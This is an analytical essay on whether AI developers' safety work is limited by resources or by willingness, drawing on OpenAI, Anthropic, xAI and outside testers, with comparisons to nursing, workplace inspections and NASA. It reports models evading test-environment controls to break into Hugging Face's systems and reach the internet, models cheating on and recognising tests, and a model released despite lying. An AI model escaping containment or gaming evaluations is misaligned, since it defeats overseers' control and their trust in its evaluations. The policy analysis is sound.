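A company can also reorganise its safety work without changing the number of people or chips assigned to it. OpenAI's Preparedness team assessed whether the company's models could cause catastrophes and designed ways to contain the risks. In August 2026 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded the team at the end of July. *OpenAI reportedly disbanded its preparedness team as part of a 'streamlining' process* (Dent, 2026) summarises the newspaper's account, in which senior staff in existing teams had taken over the work. The company was preparing to sell shares to the public, and a few weeks earlier its models had escaped a test environment and attacked the AI company Hugging Face.

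OpenAI denied the Financial Times report. "We have not disbanded the Preparedness team," a spokesperson said, adding that the company had strong research leaders for cybersecurity, biological and chemical risks, and AI that improves itself, all reporting to its head of safety, Saachi Jain. The newspaper did not withdraw its story. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI preparedness team*, pointed out that both accounts describe the same arrangement, in which senior staff in other teams are responsible for separate subjects. The dispute is over whether that still amounts to a team.

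Nobody appears to have lost a job, so a count like Glass.ai's might not have changed. The team's head, Dylan Scandinaro, stayed at the company to work on self-improving AI, according to Adnkronos' *OpenAI scioglie il team che si occupa delle IA ribelli*. The effect on safety would depend on things a headcount doesn't measure, such as whether staff still spend as many hours on testing and whether someone still compares risks across subjects. Constantin thought that no single team now had the whole picture. Jain might have it as head of safety, but also has other responsibilities.

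OpenAI's history makes the Financial Times account easier to believe. Adnkronos lists three earlier teams that the company dissolved within about two years: Superalignment, AGI Readiness and Mission Alignment. Several leaders in safety or ethics roles had also just left, including the safety leader Johannes Heidecke. But growing companies reorganise often, so it would be useful to know how many product teams OpenAI dissolved in the same period.

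### What the AI Safety Index measures

The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns to reduce large-scale risks from technology, publishes the best-known grades of AI companies' safety practices in its *AI Safety Index* (2026). The latest edition, from July, covers nine companies and uses 37 indicators, none of which measures safety staff or compute. A panel of seven experts graded the companies on matters such as tests for dangerous abilities, published safety research and protection for whistleblowers. Anthropic got the highest grade, a C+, and xAI got an F.

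The panel found no evidence of a meaningful safety team at xAI and recommended that the company build one. In its survey answers, OpenAI listed a commitment by its non-profit foundation among the actions supporting its safety plans. The foundation will invest $25 billion in health and "AI resilience", starting with at least $1 billion within a year, and its plans include paying for independent testing and safety research. But the two areas share the money, and the commitment doesn't show how OpenAI divides its own staff and chips.

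Grading results instead of resources makes sense for comparing how safe the companies' practices are, but it is less useful for explaining why they differ. A company with poor tests might have too few testers, or it might have enough and ignore them, and it would get the same low grade either way.

### From a low share to low willingness

A low safety share is the strongest evidence of low willingness when the company is rich. In the earlier allocation model, leaders who valued safety as much as growth would put as little as 3.4% of their staff on safety only if about 93% of all employees were needed to keep the company alive. That seems implausible for companies with tens of billions of dollars in revenue, unless keeping up with rivals counts as survival.

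The companies' main reply is that safety work is part of everyone's job. When OpenAI moved the Superalignment researchers into its wider research division, Holmes, in *Why OpenAI’s Safety Reorg Might Actually Be a Good Idea*, saw possible advantages but also good reasons to doubt that the new structure would give safety enough priority. One argument for this arrangement is that researchers who sit with the people training a model can influence it early, while a separate team may see it only when it is nearly finished. But integrated researchers also share the training team's deadlines, and the interviews with practitioners suggest that fairness work often gets lower priority than meeting them.

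Anthropic's later actions weaken the argument that embedded safety staff can't be counted. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, by its chief executive (Amodei, 2026), described voluntary steps the company had taken. *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* (Mathur) reported that it had moved dozens of technical employees, mostly from teams that train and run its models, to alignment, security, monitoring and safeguards, and was moving more than 100 others. A company that can transfer people from capability work to safety work must be able to tell the two apart, at least roughly.

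The claim that qualified people are scarce has some force in the short run. Raising the four companies' share from 3.4% to 10% would take more than 700 more people, which exceeds the 604 full-time equivalents that the field count recorded in all of technical AI safety research. Hiring researchers away from universities and charities would also mostly move existing safety work. But Anthropic found more than 100 people by transferring its own staff, some of them senior technical leaders. Transferred staff may need time to learn alignment research, but engineers who already run large computer systems can probably start on security and monitoring much sooner.

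OpenAI's survey answers also suggest that people are available. It received more than 1,000 applications for a $2 million programme of grants for independent research on AI and mental health, or less than $2,000 per application. Many applicants may have been unqualified, and mental health is an easier field to recruit from than alignment, but the limit there was still at least partly money. Money shouldn't seriously limit hiring, though. Even at an assumed cost of $1 million a year for each person, doubling the 373 people counted by Glass.ai would cost $373 million a year, less than 1% of OpenAI's annual revenue. Bidding for the best researchers could cost several times as much and still be affordable.

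The transfers are stronger evidence of Anthropic's willingness if it had few safety staff before them. Moving 100 people nearly doubled the company's safety staff if Glass.ai's figure of 119 was right, but added a fifth if the true number was 500. In both cases Anthropic gave up the capability work those people would have done, which is better evidence of willingness than the proportional increase.

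The last reply is that headcount measures effort, not effect. Olson mentions that a core team of about a dozen people, out of some 4,000 employees, did most of DeepMind's work on protein folding, which won a Nobel Prize. One person was the main author of Anthropic's constitution, the 84-page document on how its Claude models should behave. Olson presents these as signs that companies get a lot of public credit for small efforts, but they also show that a few people can do important work. One safety researcher may find a better way to train every future model, while monitoring for misuse takes more people or more computing power as the number of users grows. A low headcount is therefore more worrying in work like monitoring, unless software does most of it.

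## Accounts of safety decisions made under deadline

Staffing figures can't show how people decide which to move when a safety task and a launch date conflict. In 2026, people close to such decisions at frontier AI developers described several in unusual detail. One had led the rewriting of Anthropic's safety policy, and others test the developers' models from outside. OpenAI also explained why it had twice stopped training its strongest models. All of these sources had something to defend, which limits how much their accounts can prove.

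### A public promise and the people it reached

Many frontier developers publish a safety framework, a policy that links a model's dangerous abilities to the protections the developer promises. Anthropic published the first, its Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023. In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, a commentary from the research organisation GovAI, Williams and Freund count 11 other companies that have since adopted something similar. Anthropic's policy defined levels of dangerous ability and the protections each required, which it named AI Safety Levels (ASLs). The company said it would pause development and release if it couldn't put those protections in place before its models reached the next level.

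Holden Karnofsky helped devise this kind of policy in 2023 and joined Anthropic full time in January 2025. He led the work on version 3.0, which dropped the promise to pause, and explained his reasons at length when Anthropic released it on 24 February 2026. He mostly defends the change, but he also describes how the older versions affected daily work inside the company.

Karnofsky's best example of success concerns jailbreaks, which are tricks that get a model to do what its developer has forbidden. Under ASL-3, the third safety level in Anthropic's policy, the company had to make its models highly resistant to people seeking help with chemical or biological weapons. Its researchers built filters to catch such requests, and Karnofsky thinks they gave this priority largely because of the policy. But the filters were useless without the work of many other people. Engineers had to fit them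 into the systems that serve customers and keep them cheap to run. Other staff dealt with customers whose harmless requests the filters had blocked, ruled on requests for exemptions, and checked that partner companies offering the models on their own platforms ran the same filters.

The people involved worked in different departments, had other urgent tasks and held their own opinions about what was dangerous. Karnofsky believes that without a public goal, only some of them would have made the work a priority and the protection would have been weak. A senior manager at Anthropic, the Responsible Scaling Officer, tracked decisions across the company that might affect the goal. Anthropic put the ASL-3 protections into use in May 2025.

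A goal can matter more than extra staff when several teams must all finish on time. Suppose there are six teams, each with an independent 70% chance of finishing on time. All six will do so about 12% of the time. Adding enough people to one team to guarantee that it finishes raises that to 17%. A goal that everyone takes seriously, and that lifts each team's chance to 95%, raises it to 74%. The numbers are invented, but they fit Karnofsky's account, in which the attention of busy existing staff limited the work. He is still unsure whether resistance to these particular jailbreaks deserved all the effort it got.

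### When the goal was too narrow or too far away

The same pressure had mixed effects on security. To meet the ASL-3 standard, Anthropic expanded its security capacity and concentrated on protecting its model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. Much of the effort went into limiting how fast data can leave the company's network, so that such a large file would be slow to steal. Karnofsky considers these limits a reasonable bet, but he worries that Anthropic may have underinvested in what he calls the "unsexy" side of security, meaning many small improvements that help against many kinds of attack.

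Staff disagreed about what the standard required. Some thought it meant that a skilled employee with permission to use the weights should be unable to steal them, which Karnofsky considers unrealistic in the time Anthropic had. Others thought it meant something easier, which he says the company would probably have met without the new limits. Even a fully staffed team could have spent months working to the wrong interpretation.

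The levels above ASL-3 would have required Anthropic to protect its model weights against state-backed attackers, and its leaders saw a reasonable chance that models would reach the abilities that triggered this requirement within two years. Karnofsky saw no way to build such protection in time without pausing development, possibly for years, or restricting the models so heavily that the effect would be similar. He cited the research organisation RAND, which had concluded that the strongest level of security it defined was not currently possible. According to Karnofsky, staff no longer felt the urgency of the earlier work. They could try measures that would probably fail, or improve security gradually and hope the deadline moved.

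To keep a promise like this, a company must pause for the time the work needs minus the time left before the model arrives. If protection against states takes five years and the model arrives in two, the company must stop for three. If doubling the security staff cut the work to four years, the company would still have to stop for two. Hiring would have shortened such a pause but not come close to removing it. At Anthropic, the binding constraint on these goals was therefore time, and only a pause could have provided enough of it.

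The threat of a pause also affected how the company judged its own models. Karnofsky felt "an enormous amount of pressure" to conclude that they lacked the dangerous abilities, because otherwise the company would have had to pause, which he thought would do it great damage and the public little good. He does not think Anthropic made any unreasonable calls. Still, a company that must pause if its tests find dangerous abilities has a reason to interpret the results generously, and more testers would not remove that reason.

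### Version 3.0 and the charge of giving way

Under version 3.0, Anthropic keeps its ASL-3 protections whatever its rivals do. It moved the tougher measures, including protection of model weights against states, into a list of recommendations for the whole industry. It replaced the promise to pause with a published roadmap of non-binding safety goals that it calls "ambitious but achievable". Every three to six months it will also publish a report on the overall risk from its models, including some it uses only internally. It says it will make a serious effort to match any rival's stronger protections if it can do so at a similar cost.

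Williams and Freund disliked the change at first but came round to much of it. They point out that the old promise had always contained an escape clause in a footnote. The first version covered only an extreme emergency, but the second let Anthropic lower its protections if a rival was about to reach the same abilities without equivalent protections. They had already doubted that the company would ever pause. They would have liked Anthropic to promise minimum staffing or investment for the goals in its roadmap, which would have cost little compared with a pause. Anthropic then could not have blamed a missed goal on a lack of staff unless it had already met the promised minimum.

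Critics saw the change as a surrender to competition. Gallagher, in *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, quotes Anthropic's chief scientist, Jared Kaplan, who told *TIME* that the company couldn't make commitments alone while competitors were "blazing ahead". Gallagher also cites a July 2024 prediction by Dominik Hermle and Anton Leicht that companies would easily discard such policies once they became inconvenient. Hermle and Leicht reasoned that the investors and chip suppliers behind billion-dollar training runs would not tolerate safety commitments that reduced their returns, so even a developer that began with good intentions would face pressure to behave like any other business.

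Other companies' conduct makes this reading more plausible. Gallagher describes how xAI published a framework in August 2025 that barred it from releasing any model that lied more than 50% of the time on a test called MASK. A week later it released a coding model that had lied 71.9% of the time, and argued that the limit did not apply to a model meant for coding. A shortage of testers can't explain that release, because the company knew the test result. A case at Google is less clear, and might have been evasion or just late paperwork. In February 2026 Google released an update to a mode of its Gemini model that more than doubled the model's score on a reasoning benchmark, and at first told questioners that its tests of the older model still applied. It later said it had done further tests, and it published documentation for a new model a week after the update.

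Karnofsky and his critics agree that Anthropic was not going to stop for years on its own, but they disagree about whether it could have. Karnofsky argues that some companies close behind would have treated a pause as an opportunity and that most people would have dismissed the warning as alarmism. On his account, Anthropic is close to what Shlegeris calls a rushed reasonable developer. Anthropic never tried such a pause, so nobody knows what would have happened.

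Karnofsky works for Anthropic and had pushed for the new version of the policy for about a year, so he has an incentive to describe the old one as unworkable. His account is more believable where it reflects badly on his employer, as with the confusion over the security standard and the pressure on its risk assessments. His claim that the policy deserves credit for the jailbreak work is harder to check, because we don't know what Anthropic would have done without it.

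Later events complicate the claim that the company couldn't slow down alone. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026), a Greek report that draws on TechCrunch, reports that Anthropic decided to delay the first stage of training its new frontier models by six weeks. Anthropic said the decision was unrelated to any safety incident. Six weeks is far less than the years that Karnofsky thought the old policy might require, so the delay suggests that Anthropic could manage a short pause but gives little evidence of whether it could manage a long one.

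### Outside testers with days instead of weeks

Developers also let outside organisations test some models before release. In July 2026, Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* reported that some testers were getting far less time than before, in some cases days instead of weeks. Testers often share a single connection to the model with a cap on requests, so they run out before they can finish a large test.

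Money is also a problem, because models have outgrown many existing tests and harder ones use more computing power. Chris Canal, who runs the testing company EquiStamp, told Axios that a client had asked for a tougher version of a cybersecurity test in which models must find serious, unpublished software flaws. To build it responsibly, Canal would have to buy such flaws for $50,000 to $100,000 each, on a market where the Russian and North Korean governments also bid. A test with twenty flaws would cost $1 million to $2 million to build, and running it would cost more. One frontier AI company dismissed the problem and suggested that its model could look for flaws on the open internet.

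Lawrence Chan, who used to work at METR, a non-profit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, thinks these problems have a common cause. Companies give testers access voluntarily, he said, so "you have to stay on their good side." To him, short testing windows, limited access and expensive tests all feel "downstream of this problem". If he is right, testers lack time because developers choose to give them little, and testers who complain too loudly risk losing the access they have.

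In a hypothetical test, a tester wants a model to attempt 400 tasks ten times each. Each attempt takes 300 requests, so the test needs 1.2 million. The developer accepts 100 requests a minute, split evenly among four testers. At 25 requests a minute, each tester can make 180,000 requests in five days, or 15% of the number planned. Hiring more analysts would not speed this up. The tester could finish in five days if the developer raised the tester's limit to about 167 requests a minute, or at the current limit if the developer waited about a month.

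These two remedies cost the developer very different amounts. If each request costs ten cents to serve, the whole test costs $120,000. Suppose the developer has annual revenue of $40 billion, roughly what OpenAI had in August 2026, and expects the new model to raise it by 5%. Delaying the launch by two weeks would then cost about $77 million in sales. The developer may therefore keep the window short to avoid a real sacrifice, much as the fictional lender's product managers decline to freeze a system for longer. A low cap is harder to defend on cost, since the developer could raise it and keep its launch date.

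A developer might have other reasons for the cap. Chips may be scarce in the weeks before a launch, and every outside connection to an unreleased model is a possible leak. Axios wrote its article the week after OpenAI's models had broken into another company's systems during safety tests, so developers had some reason to be cautious about testing. Testers may also be short of staff. If developers release twice as many models while a testing organisation's staff stays the same size, each model gets half the attention, even when developers allow plenty of time for testing. A developer's goodwill also doesn't change the price of unpublished software flaws, although a developer could easily pay it.

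Chan also notes that models increasingly cheat on tests and recognise when they are being tested, so testers have to guess how the same model would behave outside the tests. This suggests that more time alone would not be enough. Marius Hobbhahn, who leads the testing organisation Apollo Research, has argued that the release date is the wrong deadline, because a misaligned model can do harm while its developer is still training it.

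Chan's explanation gained some support in November 2026, when OpenAI signed agreements letting Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire examine its models from inside the company. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* lists what OpenAI agreed to share according to each assessment's needs, including source code, training data and conversations with its researchers. The blogger thezvi adds in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* that Apollo will have a team of six at OpenAI for four months. The agreements came while OpenAI was under political pressure after its incidents, not after a sudden increase in the testers' funds. OpenAI linked them to an accord with the White House in which it had accepted independent assessments.

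The agreements also give assessors less than the employee-like access that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised in September. The assessors can't read the company's internal messages, and thezvi notes that none of the four projects checks whether OpenAI follows its own safety commitments. METR had proposed a broader survey of misbehaviour than the one it got. A shortage of staff or chips would not explain those limits. OpenAI says it has to balance deep access with security and confidentiality, which may be partly true, since its messages contain commercial secrets.

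Outside testers seem to be limited mainly by developers' consent for time and access, and by money for building harder tests. The evidence about consent is still thin. Most of the testers who described short testing windows to Axios are unnamed, and all of them would benefit from longer ones. The article does not include a count of how many windows shrank or any developer's reason for shrinking them. A log of every request for more time, with the developer's answer, would settle much of the question.

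### OpenAI stops training twice

The incident that alarmed Axios began as a safety test. In July 2026 OpenAI turned down the safeguards on several of its models to test how well they could hack. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes how the models got round the controls that kept them off the internet and broke into parts of the research systems of OpenAI and Hugging Face.

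OpenAI first shut down research use of its frontier models wherever they could run code or use tools that reached the internet, then examined each piece of work before letting it restart. In August it went further, and *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) announced that the company had stopped reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for its behaviour, for two weeks on the latest models it meant to release. Its largest planned reinforcement learning run stayed on hold while staff gathered evidence from smaller ones. They moved safety research to more secure systems before other work.

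OpenAI had previously monitored its models closely in the settings it considered riskiest, but not in every training run or test where models used tools. Within weeks it required monitoring for all such runs with its stronger models. When an alarm goes off, staff have 30 minutes to show that it is false, and are otherwise expected to stop the work. OpenAI can't have hired and trained many people that quickly. It must have done most of this with staff and chips it already had, so a lack of resources is an unlikely explanation for the earlier gap.

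Ignorance is a more plausible explanation. Until July, OpenAI may not have believed that its models would attack systems outside their test. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reported that most of the company's safety framework dated from 2023, when many of the dangers it covered were hypothetical. EdexLive's *OpenAI pauses some frontier AI training as model capabilities accelerate* reported Altman as saying that the August pause fulfilled a commitment to step in when the models' abilities exceeded the company's ability to keep them safe. But the company could have extended its monitoring in June, and did so only after its models had broken into someone else's systems.

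The new precautions did not prevent another escape. On 20 September a research model in training found a gap in the filters around it, got limited access to the internet and contacted a public chatbot. According to 北京商报's *OpenAI再次暂停前沿模型训练* (2026), a report in a Beijing business newspaper, the monitor raised an alarm within 15 minutes and human reviewers received it three minutes later. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November, says the company then stopped training and testing its most capable models until 1 October. The August work seems to have helped to some extent, since staff learned of this escape quickly, but they had evidently not had time, or had not thought, to close every gap.

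During the second stop, OpenAI also delayed a finished product, GPT-6.1 Astra. It held the model back on 28 September because it "didn't quite meet the bar," according to Saachi Jain, its head of safety systems. Beaumont (2026), in *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns*, reported that the model had become more persistent at finishing tasks and that OpenAI had to weigh this against unauthorised behaviour. On the same day, the company proposed in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before they continue any frontier training run of this type. It now requires such arguments, known as safety cases, as a model moves from research to staff use and then to release. IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*, a Chinese summary, notes that OpenAI expects these measures to slow its releases.

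The pauses show that a frontier developer can make time for safety when it wants to. The two pauses lasted about 25 days in total, or 7% of a year, and OpenAI got through them with no trouble visible to outsiders. ChatGPT and the company's paid services kept running throughout, so it lost progress on future models but kept its current sales. OpenAI says that the August measures brought "great cost and delays" to its research, and InfoCom reports that the company later said pausing put it at a competitive disadvantage. Without a figure, these losses can't be compared with those that a slower schedule before July would have caused.

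Before the incidents, safety work at OpenAI was probably limited mainly by how much delay its leaders would accept and what they believed about the danger. The incidents changed both, and also increased the legal and political risk of doing nothing. By November, California had sued the company, alleging an internal culture that put growth and fast development ahead of safety, and the White House had taken an interest in the industry's promises. Either greater concern for safety or fear of lawsuits and regulation could explain the 25-day pause. OpenAI's behaviour after a quiet year, with a rival ahead, will be better evidence of its motives.

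Most of this account comes from OpenAI, which was then preparing to go public and had an interest in looking careful. Anthropic also presented the comparison in its own favour, and told Axios in August that its safeguards prevented the kind of behaviour that might call for a pause. Axios pointed out that neither company was stopping altogether.

### Robinson's criticism

David Robinson left OpenAI in the autumn after three and a half years and published an essay in *The Atlantic* in early October, just after training had resumed. Robinson had overseen the safety reports for 12 frontier model launches. According to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Safety Lead Quits, Warns Company's Culture Is 'Broken'*, the essay describes work at OpenAI as "perpetual sprints". The company releases systems, learns from what goes wrong and improves its safeguards, a method that Robinson believes "guarantees periodic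 failures".

In an extract reproduced in Drudge Retort's *AI Safety Employee Quits, Calls for Nuclear-Level Safeguards*, Robinson, the former safety lead, calls colleagues smart and hard-working people who "try to make good choices" but still can't reach the level of care the work needs. The engineers in Repenning and Sterman's studies were in much the same position, since they didn't lack effort either. Robinson wants several independent layers of protection and slow, careful planning, as in nuclear power stations and busy airports, so that one person's mistake can't cause a disaster.

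That proposal involves both kinds of barrier. Robinson describes a missing skill, writing that AI companies "don't know how" to work in this way but other people do. However, OpenAI could afford to hire many safety engineers from aviation and nuclear power. They would need time to learn how AI systems fail, and then enough authority to hold up a launch. Robinson considered staying to argue for this from the inside, but Tom's Hardware's *Former OpenAI safety employee says company's safety culture is broken* reports that Robinson concluded the company's speed made it next to impossible.

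ynet's *עוד בכיר נוטש את OpenAI ומזהיר* reports OpenAI's reply that it does not hesitate to pause training or delay launches when necessary. It had just done both, which is a fair answer to the claim that it never stops but a weaker one to Robinson's main complaint, because the pauses were reactions to failures. A developer that planned as Robinson suggests would have found the gap in its filters before a model did.

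Other insiders may now be more reluctant to speak. In October 2026 OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers who had worked closely with METR on its report about the Hugging Face incident, for what it called a breach of trust over sensitive information. The Associated Press reported that the researchers dispute this and accuse the company of putting its own interests ahead of safety.

Robinson gave up a job to publish the criticism, which makes it more credible than a complaint from someone asking for a bigger budget. But leaving in protest may also have affected Robinson's view of the years before. Someone who writes the safety report for a launch knows how little time there was to write it, but may never learn what managers gave up, or refused to give up, when they set the date.

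## Experiments and natural experiments on staffing and time in other fields

An insider such as Robinson can describe a rushed launch but can't repeat it with a longer schedule to see what changes. Researchers can come closer with an experiment, in which they change one thing for some participants, such as the time they have, and compare them with the rest. If participants are assigned at random, the groups should otherwise be alike on average. A natural experiment makes much the same comparison using a change that someone else made, such as a new law. Deng and colleagues' review showed that controlled experiments are rare in research on responsible AI, so the better evidence on cause and effect comes from other fields.

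### Seminary students in a hurry

In *From Jerusalem to Jericho*, Darley and Batson (1973) tested how hurry affects people who have good reason to help a stranger. They asked students at Princeton Theological Seminary to walk to the building next door and record a short talk. An assistant told some students that they were late, others that the staff were ready for them, and the rest that they had a few minutes to spare. On the way, each student passed a man slumped in a doorway, coughing and groaning. The man worked for the researchers and rated how much help each student gave.

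Among students with time to spare, 63% offered some help, even if they only told someone else about the man. Only 45% of those the staff were ready for did so, and 10% of those who thought they were late.

Stopping would have delayed a student by a few minutes and perhaps annoyed a researcher. By the standard set out earlier, these students faced a choice rather than a constraint, because any of them could have accepted the delay. But many don't seem to have experienced it as a choice. Almost all later recalled a man who might have needed help, but some said this had not occurred to them as they walked past. Others seem to have decided not to stop, and arrived looking anxious. Darley and Batson pointed out that these students were hurrying because a researcher was depending on them. "Conflict, rather than callousness, can explain their failure to stop," they wrote. A data scientist who skips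 a fairness test because a product team is waiting may be in a similar position.

The main weakness is that Darley and Batson analysed only 40 students. Their percentages are consistent with groups of 8, 22 and 10, which were uneven partly because of a mistake in assigning students. The 10% helping rate was therefore one student out of ten, and one more helper would have doubled it.

The small numbers matter even more for the experiment's other result. Some students were preparing a talk on the parable of the Good Samaritan, in which a traveller helps an injured stranger, and the others a talk on careers. Of the 19 students with the parable, 53% helped, against 29% of the 21 others. Darley and Batson found that this difference was not statistically significant, but its margin of error is about 30 points either way, so the true effect could be anything from nothing to very large. The experiment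 therefore doesn't prove that reminding staff of their values is useless.

The students' religious outlook didn't predict who stopped either. But they had all chosen to attend a seminary, so their wish to help probably varied less than it would among the employees of an ordinary company.

### Changing what people intend

Telling students that they were late presumably did not change their values. By contrast, *Does changing behavioural intentions engender behavior change* (Webb and Sheeran, 2006) combined 47 experimental tests in which researchers tried to change what people intended to do. Each test randomly assigned people to a treatment that strengthened their intentions or to a control group, then compared the two groups' behaviour.

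Studies of this kind express their results in a common unit, the difference between the groups' averages divided by the standard deviation, which measures how much individuals vary:

d = (average of treated group − average of control group) / standard deviation

The treatments strengthened intentions by d = 0.66 but changed behaviour by only d = 0.36. If intentions and behaviour both follow a bell curve, the average treated person scored higher than about 75% of the control group on intentions, but only about 64% on behaviour. With no effect, both figures would be 50%.

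Intentions look more powerful in surveys and other non-experimental studies than in experiments. McDermott (2016) cites an average correlation of 0.53 between intention and behaviour, so intentions account for 28% of the variation in behaviour. But people who already exercise, for example, also tend to say they intend to exercise. *The Intention-Behavior Gap*, a later review, warns that changing a good predictor of behaviour may change the behaviour much less than the correlation suggests. Rhodes and Dickau's 2012 meta-analysis of exercise experiments found an even weaker effect than Webb and Sheeran had.

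The averages don't show why behaviour changed less than intentions did. Some people may have lacked time or money, while others may have forgotten or gone back to old habits. Webb and Sheeran included only treatments that had changed intentions, and some of these may have affected behaviour in other ways, for instance by teaching a skill. In that case, the figure of 0.36 overstates the effect of intentions alone. The gap could well be wider in a company, where the director who forms the intention is seldom the person who does the work.

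### More nurses in Queensland

The best natural experiment on staffing comes from the Australian state of Queensland, which began to require minimum numbers of nurses in some of its hospitals in July 2016. The Hartmann Science Center, a medical company's research site, gives the ratios as one nurse for every four patients by day and one for every seven at night. *Effects of nurse-to-patient ratio legislation on nurse staffing and patient mortality* (McHugh, Aiken and colleagues, 2021) compared these hospitals with others that the rule did not cover, before it began and two years afterwards.

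The data covered 231,902 patients from 2016 and 257,253 from 2018. Death rates fell significantly in hospitals under the minimum nurse-to-patient ratio rule and did not change significantly in the others, according to Physician's Weekly (2021). The Hartmann summary reports that patients in hospitals under the rule also went home sooner and were no more likely to come back. QUT's announcement, *Minimum nurse-to-patient ratios policy saves lives and lowers costs*, presented the rule as saving money too.

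A design like this estimates the effect of a rule by subtracting one change from another:

effect = (R₂₀₁₈ − R₂₀₁₆) − (C₂₀₁₈ − C₂₀₁₆)

R is the death rate in hospitals under the rule and C is the death rate in the comparison hospitals. In a made-up example, if R fell from 30 to 27 deaths per thousand patients while C rose from 30 to 31, the estimated effect would be four fewer deaths per thousand. The subtraction removes the effect of anything that affected all the hospitals equally, such as a bad flu season, but not of something that happened only in the hospitals under the rule, such as the opening of a new surgical unit.

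The study's main weakness is that the state decided which hospitals had to comply, whereas a lottery would have made the two groups more alike. The researchers also surveyed nurses, but only 32% replied in 2016 and 27% in 2018, according to Queensland Health slides on the design. Queensland Health had brought in the researchers to evaluate its own policy, according to its page *Nurse-to-patient ratios*. It presumably hoped for a good result, although the University of Pennsylvania team had done similar studies in more than 30 countries.

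The Queensland rule also combined resources with compulsion. Hospitals had to keep the nurses on the wards, so managers could not move them elsewhere when money was short. The results are good evidence that more nurses save lives when a hospital must use them for patient care. They don't show what the same hospitals would have done with extra money and no rule, and the strong claim about resources depends on that.

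Who fills a staffing gap also matters. Griffiths, Saville and colleagues (2024), in *Nursing Team Composition and Mortality Following Acute Hospital Admission*, followed 626,313 admissions at four British hospital groups. Patients who had been through days with few nurses were more likely to die, and temporary staff reduced the extra risk but did not remove it. *Cost-effectiveness of eliminating hospital understaffing by nursing staff* reports that the risk of death rose by about 8% for each of the first five days on which a ward had fewer registered nurses than its own average. It covers the same number of admissions, so it probably uses the same data. If the daily increases multiply, five such days raise the risk by about 46%. The short-staffed days were not randomly assigned, and a ward may be short of nurses for the same reason that its patients are doing badly, such as an outbreak of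 infection. Still, the result for temporary staff is a reason not to expect a borrowed data scientist to help as much as a permanent one.

### Random inspections in California

An inspection makes neglecting safety more expensive for a company without giving it extra staff. Measuring the effect of inspections is hard because inspectors often visit workplaces that have just had an accident or a complaint. These workplaces look more dangerous than others, and their injuries may then fall only because the previous year was unusually bad. *OSHA Inspections Low Cost RCT Summary* (2014) warns that ordinary comparisons of inspected and uninspected firms can be highly inaccurate.

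California's workplace safety regulator avoided this problem by choosing some of its inspections at random. *Randomized government safety inspections reduce worker injuries with no detectable job loss* (Levine, Toffel and Johnson, 2012) compared 409 randomly chosen workplaces with 409 similar ones that were eligible but not chosen. Levine (2012) told a committee of the US House of Representatives that the inspected firms had 9% fewer injuries and 26% lower injury compensation costs. The researchers found no effect on employment, wages, sales or credit ratings.

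Together, the two percentages imply that the average cost of an injury fell by about 19% (0.74/0.91 ≈ 0.81). The inspections may therefore have prevented serious injuries in particular, though a few very expensive claims can change an average a lot.

If firms made their workplaces safer without any new funding, they must have had some unused capacity to do so before the inspector came, which favours willingness as the explanation. But an owner who learns from an inspector that a saw needs a guard has also received free expert advice, which is a resource. Levine and colleagues' comparison can't separate the effect of this advice from the effect of fearing a fine. A trial that sent some firms an adviser with no power to fine them could separate the two.

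The firms were all small, with a single plant each, according to Harvard's summary for managers (2012), so the result may not hold for large companies with legal departments. The study detected no job losses, but it could have missed small ones. In *The evidence is in*, Brad Hammock, a lawyer for employers, said the drop in injuries was no surprise because preventing them is the purpose of enforcement, and that it would be a bigger story if enforcement had no effect.

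### Workforce cuts and schedule pressure at NASA

NASA's space shuttle programme is a case involving staffing, money and time over ten years. The shuttle Columbia broke up on its return to Earth in February 2003, killing its seven crew, after foam from the fuel tank had damaged its left wing during launch. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board's *Why The Accident Occurred* (2003) traces the organisational causes. The shuttle workforce, including contractors, fell 42%, from 30,091 in 1993 to 17,462 in 2002. The programme's budget lost about 40% of its purchasing power over the decade, while NASA's overall budget lost 13%.

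These cuts were only partly forced on NASA. The White House and Congress kept its budget almost flat, but its leaders chose to keep every major programme and work more efficiently rather than drop one. They also repeatedly used shuttle money to cover the rising costs of the International Space Station, including $190 million in 1997. The shuttle's managers still faced a real shortage, much like a safety team whose company has hired product engineers instead.

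NASA had also fixed 19 February 2004 as the launch date for Node 2, a section of the space station, to regain credibility with the White House and Congress. Meeting that date required ten flights in less than 16 months. Headquarters sent managers a screensaver that counted down to it. Senior managers told the investigators there was no undue pressure. The workforce said there was, and the Board concluded that the evidence supported the workforce.

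In October 2002, foam came off another shuttle's tank and damaged one of its rockets. Managers had classified every earlier loss of foam they knew of from that spot as an anomaly that engineers had to resolve. This time they chose a less serious category and allowed two more flights, the second of which was Columbia's last, before the explanation was due. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board thought the goal of finishing Node 2 on time had encouraged them to keep flying.

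The effects of limited resources and of unwillingness are unusually easy to tell apart on that last flight. No camera on the ground had a clear view of the foam hitting the wing, and one was out of focus. The Board linked the poor coverage to cuts in NASA's budgets and camera teams. After the launch, staff made three separate requests for pictures of the wing in orbit. Asking the military for them would have taken very little staff time, but managers declined because they believed foam could not hurt the shuttle and were worried about the schedule. More staff might have produced better pictures of the launch but would not have changed the managers' minds.

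One accident with no comparison group can't show how much each cause contributed, and the investigators already knew the outcome. NASA had lost the shuttle Challenger in 1986, before these cuts, and the commission that investigated found schedule pressure then too. The shuttle flew 87 missions between the two accidents. The Board wrote that there was "no straightforward answer" to whether the budgets had threatened safety. It described managers gradually accepting more risk, much as Rasmussen's theory of drift would predict.

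It recommended a flight schedule "consistent with available resources". This implies that a shortage is a mismatch between the work and the people available to do it. If NASA had staff for four safe flights and planned five, it could remove the shortage by hiring or by flying less. A lack of people is therefore a weaker excuse when the organisation sets its own schedule.

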